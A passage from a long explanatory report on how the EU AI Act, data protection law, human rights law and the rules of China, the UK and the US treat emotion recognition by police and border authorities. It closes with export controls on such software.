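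Systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly after that date. The rule applies to models rather than individual devices, so a manufacturer that lawfully sold one camera of a given model before that date can keep selling identical ones without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A police force could therefore buy an old model in 2029 and use it for more than a year before the requirements applied.

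The Digital Omnibus also added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It left the bans on emotion recognition, political categorisation and crime prediction unchanged, and did not add a ban on emotion recognition by police.

How strictly authorities will enforce the existing bans is still largely unclear. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no regulator had announced any action under them, and that responsibility for enforcement was spread among many national authorities. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides how far it can fine its own public authorities.

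### Five systems under the Act

These are the likely classifications of five systems that a public authority in the EU might use:

| System | Likely status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Police camera that scores protesters' anger | High-risk | Annex III, point 1(c) |
| Police camera that labels people anti-government | Banned | Article 5(1)(g) |
| Lie detector in a border interview | High-risk | Annex III, point 7(a) |
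| Police tool that uses sentiment in posts to flag possible extremists | High-risk | Annex III, point 6(e) |
| System that an intelligence service uses only for national security | Outside the Act | Article 2(3) |

A camera at a protest counts as emotion recognition only if it analyses individuals. According to the European Commission, a system that measures only the general noise and mood of a crowd does not count. A system that scores each face and then reports an average does count, because it has to infer individuals' emotions first. The concert cameras in the draft guidelines work this way.

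The police would also need to identify angry protesters to take action against them later. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public except to search for certain victims or missing people, to prevent a serious threat such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. Identifying someone because they looked angry at a protest fits none of these exceptions. Police could still record the protest and run facial recognition afterwards, which the Act classes as high-risk but does not ban outright.

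A system that labels people as anti-government infers a political opinion from biometric data, so it is illegal unless a court accepts the broad reading of the law enforcement wording. A vendor might try to sell it as a detector of "hostility" instead. Software that measured hostility in general would be emotion recognition and therefore high-risk, but software that measured hostility towards the government would still infer a political opinion and fall under the ban.

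A lie detector used in border interviews is high-risk under the Act even if it only supplements a guard's own questions. If it uses the traveller's face or voice, it probably also counts as emotion recognition, and the authority would normally have to tell the traveller about it. That duty has an exception for detecting crimes, which might cover a search for smugglers but not a routine check of whether someone qualifies for a visa. A research project such as iBorderCtrl could not avoid the Act altogether by calling its border pilot a test, because the exemption for testing before sale does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

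Sentiment analysis software that reads only text uses no biometric data, so the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition and its ban on inferring political opinions do not apply to it. The AI Act Service Desk describes a police system that uses sentiment, posting patterns and online contacts to flag people for possible links to extremism. It considers the system high-risk because it profiles people, but says it is not illegal social scoring because it monitors radicalisation within a specific context.

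Police may therefore use AI, under certain conditions, to infer political opinions from what people write, but the Act bans the same inference from their faces. This distinction makes some sense, because people choose what to post and their words are much better evidence of their views. But reading posts is also more useful to a state that wants to find its critics. If a tool also analysed speakers' voices in videos, it would use biometric data and the ban could apply.

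The Act would not cover even a camera that labelled people anti-government if an intelligence service used it only for national security. National law and human rights law could still restrict it. If the service passed the labels to police for criminal investigations, the Act would probably apply to that use, because the purpose would no longer be exclusively national security.

### What data protection law adds

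Two older laws apply alongside the Act. The GDPR covers companies and most public bodies, and the Law Enforcement Directive covers police and other authorities when they deal with crime. Both already restrict systems that won't have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements until 2027 or later, and they apply to text as well as biometric data.

Both laws give special protection to data that reveal political opinions. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, police may process such data only when strictly necessary and with safeguards for the person's rights. Police would have to meet that standard to record someone as "anti-government" based on their posts, even though the AI Act does not ban the tool that produced the label.

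An anger score has weaker protection because the GDPR and the Directive give biometric data special protection only when someone processes them to uniquely identify a person. A camera that scored anonymous faces might therefore process no specially protected data, unless the score also revealed something like a person's health or political opinions.

The Directive also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. An authority could try to avoid this rule by having an officer approve each decision. But EU data protection authorities rejected human review as a sufficient safeguard in their 2023 guidelines on police facial recognition, because people are prone to bias and error, according to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*. Parts of those guidelines may also apply to other biometric tools. Like the AI Act, however,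 both data protection laws exclude national security.

### The dispute over a full ban

In a joint opinion on the draft Act in June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and recommended banning it, except for certain health and research purposes. In 2023, the European Parliament proposed a ban that would have covered policing and border control as well as work and education. The ban in the final law, which Parliament negotiated with the member states' governments, covers only work and education.

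Campaigners for a full ban, including ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, argue that safeguards can't fix a technology whose basic assumptions are wrong. People scowl for reasons other than anger, and better record-keeping and human oversight don't change that. The campaigners also argue that the state has no business trying to read people's feelings, even with a system that worked.

The Act's own reasoning gives them a further argument. Recital 44 justifies the ban at work and in education partly by the imbalance of power between an institution and the people in it. The AI Act Service Desk describes policing as involving "a significant degree of power imbalance" that may lead to surveillance or arrest, and people who deal with migration authorities as often particularly vulnerable. It is hard to see why a power imbalance justifies a ban at work and in education but not in policing or migration control.

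The legislators had reasons not to ban emotion recognition entirely. It has possible medical and safety uses, and the Act defines it broadly enough to include video games that respond to a player's frustration and watches that track their owner's mood. Member states' governments also wanted to keep tools that might help the police. The Act generally allows risky systems if they meet conditions meant to make them accurate and limit harm. The European Commission expects this approach to encourage trust in AI and its use in sensitive areas.

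The argument about games and watches supports exceptions to a ban more than it supports letting police use the technology. The data protection authorities' proposal already had exceptions for health and research, and legislators could have added others without exempting interrogations and border checks.

One advantage of conditional approval over a ban is that legislators don't have to predict what future systems will be able to do. If assessors required evidence that a lie detector worked on real suspects, most products would probably fail, but a manufacturer that supplied the evidence could sell its system. If assessors instead accepted tests on volunteers or agreement with annotators, they would give official approval under the Act to systems that nobody had shown to work. Neither standard would address the objection that a state should not try to read people's feelings.

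## Human rights law, other countries' rules and export controls

OpenGlobalRights' *How emotion recognition software strengthens dictatorships and threatens democracies* raises the question of whether emotion recognition would be acceptable if it never made a mistake. It describes an imagined rally in Pyongyang where soldiers have cameras that reveal with certainty who in the cheering crowd is pretending.

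Campaigners for a full ban in the EU objected that the tools do not work and that states should not read people's feelings even with tools that do. Both objections count against the systems now on sale, but more accurate software would weaken only the first.

In the earlier example, the system exposed 240,000 of a state's 300,000 private opponents and wrongly flagged 70,000 of the other 700,000 people. If engineers raised its hit rate to 99 per cent and cut its false positive rate to 0.1 per cent, it would wrongly flag only 700 people, which would answer most of the accuracy objection. But it would also expose 297,000 opponents, which would make it more harmful under the rights objection.

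Objecting to emotion recognition because it is inaccurate is practical, since evidence can settle the question and even a government that cares little about privacy has no use for a tool that doesn't work. But anyone who objects only on this ground has to drop their opposition once a system passes a proper test. Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) makes this point about the EU AI Act, whose limits on emotion recognition rest largely on the unreliability of current systems.

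### Freedom of thought and opinion

The rights objection has a basis in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty that more than 170 states have joined. Article 18 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions without interference. Within these rights, lawyers distinguish the *forum internum*, or inner realm of the mind, from what a person says or does.

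Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict expression if it does so by law and the restriction is necessary and proportionate for a purpose such as national security or public order. It may not restrict thoughts or opinions for any purpose. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors compliance with the Covenant. Its *General comment No. 22* (1993) states that Article 18 "does not permit any limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought. *General comment No. 34* (2011) adds that a state can never need to suspend freedom of opinion, even in an emergency.

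The difference exists partly because the permitted reasons for restricting expression all concern effects on other people, and a private opinion has none. Other freedoms also depend on freedom of thought, since people who cannot think freely have few views of their own to express. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, quotes René Cassin, a French delegate who helped to draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, calling freedom of thought "the origin of all other rights". The drafters regarded the suppression of dissidents as a typical violation of this freedom.

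Ahmed Shaheed wrote the report as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert who reports to the General Assembly. It was the first attempt within the UN to set out in full what freedom of thought covers. He identified four possible elements: freedom not to reveal one's thoughts, freedom from punishment for them, protection against improper attempts to alter them, and a duty on states to create conditions in which people can think freely.

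The ban on punishment applies most clearly to a search for dissent. Shaheed writes that punishing people for their thoughts can violate the right whether or not those thoughts were identified correctly. The Human Rights Committee likewise protects people's "actual, perceived or supposed opinions", and it counts harassment and intimidation, as well as arrest, as violations. If police detained the frowning man because software had labelled him disloyal, they would violate his freedom of opinion even if he was only squinting at the slides.

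In *Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), which concerned a kind of loyalty test, the Committee found that South Korea had violated the Covenant by pressing a prisoner to renounce his supposed communist beliefs in exchange for better treatment and a better chance of parole. The prison authorities used no sensors. Using emotion recognition to check whether such a renunciation was sincere would be a further intrusion.

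It is harder to say whether a camera violates the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts. The Committee says that nobody can be "compelled to reveal his thoughts". An officer who forces a suspect to take a polygraph test compels him, but a camera in a hall does not make anyone do anything. A critic can reply that the freedom to keep an opinion to oneself, which the Committee also protects, is worthless if the state can read the opinion anyway. But a detective who guesses a suspect's politics from the posters in his window also learns something the suspect has not told him, and an absolute ban on such inferences would make ordinary investigation impossible.

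Lawyers and scientists also disagree about whether an emotion is a thought. Shaheed reports that the legal scholar Nita Farahany limits "thought" to mental products with rich content and excludes emotions, while others consider emotions inseparable from thinking. On Farahany's view, a system that only labelled the man "angry" might not affect his freedom of thought. Labelling him "anti-government" would mean inferring an opinion, whatever signal the system used. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that an intention to vote for a particular party can count as a thought.

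These rights have had little practical effect so far. Shaheed found that the Human Rights Committee had ruled on freedom of thought in at most one case, preferring to decide complaints under other rights. He quotes a description of freedom of thought as "the only human right without any real application". China, which has the best-documented market for emotion recognition systems, signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it is not fully bound by the treaty. North Korea has been a party since 1981.

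A person whose case falls outside the absolute protection can still rely on the right to privacy in Article 17. But that article prohibits only arbitrary or unlawful interference, so a government can defend its interference on security grounds.

### If the system always worked

Alexandra Prégent's *Emotional privacy* (2026), a philosophy dissertation at Leiden University, is the fullest account of what would be wrong with a flawless emotion recognition system. Prégent assumes that the technology reads emotions perfectly, in real time and in every culture, and argues that this success would itself do harm.

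The argument starts from the premise that people use their faces and voices to apologise, reassure and keep the peace, as well as showing feelings unintentionally. In a related book chapter, *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), Prégent describes a doctor who hides her worry to calm a patient and a teacher who hides his frustration from a struggling pupil. Neither is exactly lying, but their expressions work because the other person can't tell what they really feel.

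Prégent's dissertation proposes a moral right to emotional privacy. A technology violates this right when it defeats people's "expressive discretion", their ability to manage how easily others can read their feelings. A blush or an unusually perceptive friend does not violate it, because people can still usually influence how others see them.

In two of Prégent's scenarios, software reads a woman's emotions correctly. In one, a surgeon in a custody dispute arrives at work composed and ready to operate. The hospital's monitor announces in front of her colleagues that she is "not emotionally ready" and locks her out of signing orders, so she can no longer keep her divorce out of the hospital. In the other, a minister apologises on television after a teenager's murder. Viewers' phones rate her remorse at 10 per cent, commentators discuss the score instead of her reasons, and the apology fails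 to calm anyone.

Dissidents also depend on being able to hide their feelings. Under a government that punishes opposition, this is often the only protection a person has left, and a perfect emotion reader would remove it. Because it would detect emotions rather than opinions, the cameras in Pyongyang would also expose loyal citizens who were faking joy because they were physically uncomfortable.

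The political effect of emotion recognition also depends on who can use it. If everyone at a pro-government rally had the software on their phones, they would discover how many of their neighbours were only pretending to support the government. The software might then be a greater threat to the government than to the people at the rally, so the government would presumably keep it from the public.

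### The reply that people already read faces

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has challenged critics of surveillance cameras to explain what a camera does to people in the street that a neighbour watching from her window does not, and he later put the same challenge to critics of brain-reading technology. The equivalent argument for emotion recognition would be that people routinely read each other's faces without violating anyone's rights, so a machine that does it better needs no special justification.

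Prégent answers that many small improvements can turn one practice into another, as they turned the mobile phone into a pocket computer. A human observer makes a tentative guess, knows something about the situation and can ask whether the guess is right, whereas a flawless system would deliver a continuous verdict that the person being observed could not influence. This is persuasive for a flawless system, but Prégent assumes that such a system has "by definition" crossed the threshold into a different practice, and concedes that the threshold is almost impossible to locate in practice. The argument is therefore less persuasive for a system that is only quite good.

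Two earlier replies to Ryberg apply better to the detection of dissent. Annabelle Lever points to the state's power to coerce people, and Benjamin Goold to its capacity to monitor them and keep records. A neighbour who sees a man frown at the leader's portrait may think less of him, but the police can record the frown and arrest him. Ryberg objects that these differences do not show a violation of privacy. That may be right, but an argument from freedom of opinion does not need to show one. Freedom of opinion already forbids an officer to arrest someone for looking disloyal, with or without software, so the comparison with human observers cannot justify using software to do what an officer may not.

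### Whether security can justify it

Prégent accepts that other interests can outweigh the right to emotional privacy, and suggests that monitoring might be justified for people with dementia who can no longer say that they are in pain. A flawless system might also flag violent people before they attacked anyone. But Prégent argues that a government cannot simply weigh one person's privacy against everyone's safety, because society as a whole depends on people being able to manage their expressions. The government would have to show that the benefit outweighed the loss to society and that no less intrusive method would work. Prégent leaves the question of how to balance emotional privacy against security to later research.

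The best case for an exception is probably airport security. If a scanner could detect an intention to blow up an aircraft, searching the flagged passenger's bag would take ten minutes and might save hundreds of lives. Even the absolute rule might permit the search, since it is not obviously a punishment for a thought, but scanning the minds of all the other passengers would be harder to defend. Shaheed says states must never punish people for intentions they have not carried out, which would rule out imprisoning the passenger for the intention alone. He is also concerned about terrorism laws that let prosecutors win convictions without proving a correspondingly serious act.

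This argument works only if the scanner can read intentions. Even a perfect emotion scanner would detect fear in both a bomber and a passenger who is afraid of flying. The argument also does not justify searching for private opposition, because holding an opinion is not a harm that the state may prevent.

A ruling party might instead ask its members to volunteer. Prégent doubts that such consent would be enough, because someone can agree to reveal a feeling once without agreeing to lose control over what others can read. A loyalty test also puts pressure on members to consent, because if every enthusiastic member agrees to a scan, anyone who refuses looks disloyal. That pressure is greatest on the people with the most to hide.

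### China

Most of the rules that governments outside the EU have adopted regulate collecting personal data or identifying people, not inferring what people think or feel. They therefore cover emotion recognition only when it involves collecting personal data or identifying someone.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats biometric data and religious belief as sensitive. Companies may process such data only for a specific purpose and when strictly necessary, and if they rely on consent, they must obtain it separately. Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them, and clear signs must mark them. Operators may not use the images for anything else without each person's separate consent. A shopping centre would probably break this rule if it ran its security footage through mood-detection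 software to improve its displays.

Police have much more freedom, because public security is the purpose that Article 26 permits. The law still applies to state bodies, which must stay within their legal powers and collect no more than their duties require. But they do not need consent to carry out those duties, and they need not inform people if doing so would interfere with them.

The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, added rules on facial recognition that took effect on 1 June 2025. Organisations may not make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would do. They may not install facial recognition equipment in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets. They must register with the authorities once they store the faces of 100,000 people. In public places, the test is again whether public security requires the equipment.

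The 2025 rules define facial recognition as the use of facial information to identify someone, so they seem not to cover software that scores strangers' anger without identifying them. A 2023 draft would have banned using the technology to analyse people's ethnicity, religion or health, with exceptions for national and public security, but the final version left the ban out.

### The United Kingdom

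In October 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) told organisations to assess the risks to the public before using emotion analysis. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said such technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever" (*Immature biometric technologies could be discriminating against people*, 2022). Computer Weekly's *ICO warns against using biometrics for emotional analysis* describes this as the regulator's first blanket warning that a technology was ineffective. Slaughter and May's *ICO warns immature biometric technologies could discriminate* reports Bonner as saying that the office had yet to see any emotion AI that met data protection law.

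In its 2022 warning, the ICO objected almost entirely on grounds of accuracy, and the warning changed no law. On its page *Biometrics technologies*, the ICO threatened to investigate organisations that put vulnerable people at risk. It then consulted on new guidance between August and October 2023. EPIC (2023), an American privacy group that responded, describes the draft as covering how the law applies to biometric recognition systems. The guidance that the ICO published in February 2024 also concerns identifying people, so it largely leaves out the subject of the 2022 warning. In June 2025, the ICO promised to set a high standard for AI that infers emotions or intentions from people's bodies or behaviour.

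British law has no equivalent of the AI Act's bans. As in the EU, data protection law gives biometric data special protection only when they are used to identify someone. A challenge to police use of emotion recognition would probably rely on human rights law instead. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The same reasoning could apply to cameras used to detect hostility. In December 2025, the Home Office began consulting on a legal framework for police facial recognition, and asked whether the framework should also cover technology that infers emotions.

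### The United States

No federal statute deals specifically with emotion recognition. Several older or narrower laws come close:

| Law | What it restricts | Does it reach emotion recognition by police? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act (1974) | Federal records of how people use their First Amendment rights | Possibly, but with an exception for law enforcement |
| Employee Polygraph Protection Act (1988) | Lie detectors in most private workplaces | No, government employers are exempt |
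| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (2008) | Companies that collect face scans or voiceprints without written consent | No, state and local government are exempt |
| Washington facial recognition law (2020) | Government use of facial recognition, including on people chosen for their political views | Only if the system also identifies or tracks people |
| Maine facial surveillance law (2021) | Officials' use of software that captures information from faces | Possibly, but with an exception for serious crimes |

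The US Privacy Act comes closest to a rule against keeping files on dissidents. Congress passed it after the Watergate scandal, and it generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise freedoms such as speech and assembly. A note that someone looked furious at a presidential rally might count as such a record. But agencies may keep records that are relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity, and the Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, which excludes most foreign travellers.

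The Polygraph Protection Act's definition of lie detectors includes voice stress analysers and similar devices, so it could cover newer software used to judge honesty from a person's face. The Act restricts employers' use of lie detectors on workers, but not police use on suspects.

The US Constitution gives suspects some protection during questioning. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed police to have a suspect's blood tested without his consent. But it suggested that forcing someone to take a lie detector test would be different, because the test draws out the equivalent of testimony, and the Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to testify against themselves. That reasoning might apply to a camera that measured a suspect's pulse while an officer questioned him, but it is much less likely to help a person in a crowd. In *United States v. Dionisio*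 (1973), the Court wrote that nobody can reasonably expect his face to be a mystery to the world, although it was referring to what a face looks like, not what software might infer from it.

State laws on biometric data often depend on identification too. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Illinois law covers only data capable of identifying someone, which would exclude many anonymous emotion scores. California is one of the few states to mention emotion recognition by name. Since January 2026, its privacy rules have required covered businesses to assess the risks before using people's data to train emotion recognition, but the rules do not apply to government agencies.

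### Restrictions on trade

Governments can also try to keep the technology, or the parts it needs, away from those who would abuse it. The United States does this mainly through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot be sent certain American goods, software or technology without a licence. In October 2019, the Commerce Department added 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight Chinese companies to the list because of human rights abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities. The companies included Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii, the maker of Face++. The department added Tiandy, the maker of the pulse-reading camera, in December 2022.

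Listing can make it harder for a company to buy advanced chips, but it does not stop it from selling its own products. Tiandy was showing its camera to foreign police forces in Beijing three and a half years after it was listed. The list also targets organisations, not emotion recognition itself, so a small unlisted vendor can buy the same American components freely.

A separate American rule covers some of the technology itself, requiring a licence to export polygraphs, "psychological stress analysis equipment" and software specially designed for them to most countries other than close allies. An American company would probably need a licence to sell a voice-based lie detector to a foreign police force, but probably not to sell software that measures shoppers' moods, even if the customer could use the same software on a crowd of protesters.

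The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 controls goods with both civilian and military or security uses. Under Article 5, authorities can require a licence for surveillance products that are not on the EU's control list if the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Exporters who discover such a risk through their own checks must report it. But the article covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance using data from information or telecommunication systems.

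In its October 2024 guidelines on this rule, the European Commission concluded that ordinary cameras filming a public place do not qualify, but that facial or emotion recognition software that analyses stored video could. Authorities must then decide whether the software was specially designed for covert use. A vendor can usually point to an innocent purpose such as market research. However, the Commission accepts that surveillance in a public place can be covert if someone uses the data for purposes people do not know about.

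Amnesty International's *Out of Control* (2020) reports that the Dutch company Noldus sold its FaceReader software to Chinese institutions connected with public security and the police. Noldus replied that its products are research tools and unsuitable for mass surveillance. Under the current rule, the outcome for such a sale would depend on how the authorities weighed the software's design against the buyer's identity.

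The AI Act does not prevent such exports, because its bans apply to selling and using systems within the EU. A European company could develop software that infers political opinions from faces and sell it only abroad without breaking the bans. Tighter export rules would have little effect in China, where local companies already make these products. They could have more effect in countries that have no such industry and would have to import the software.

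OpenGlobalRights therefore proposes an international moratorium, starting with Digital Nations, a small group of governments with advanced technology sectors. An agreement among these governments could restrict what their companies sell and what their police buy. China does not belong to the group, so its vendors could keep exporting unless the buyers' governments also refused the technology.
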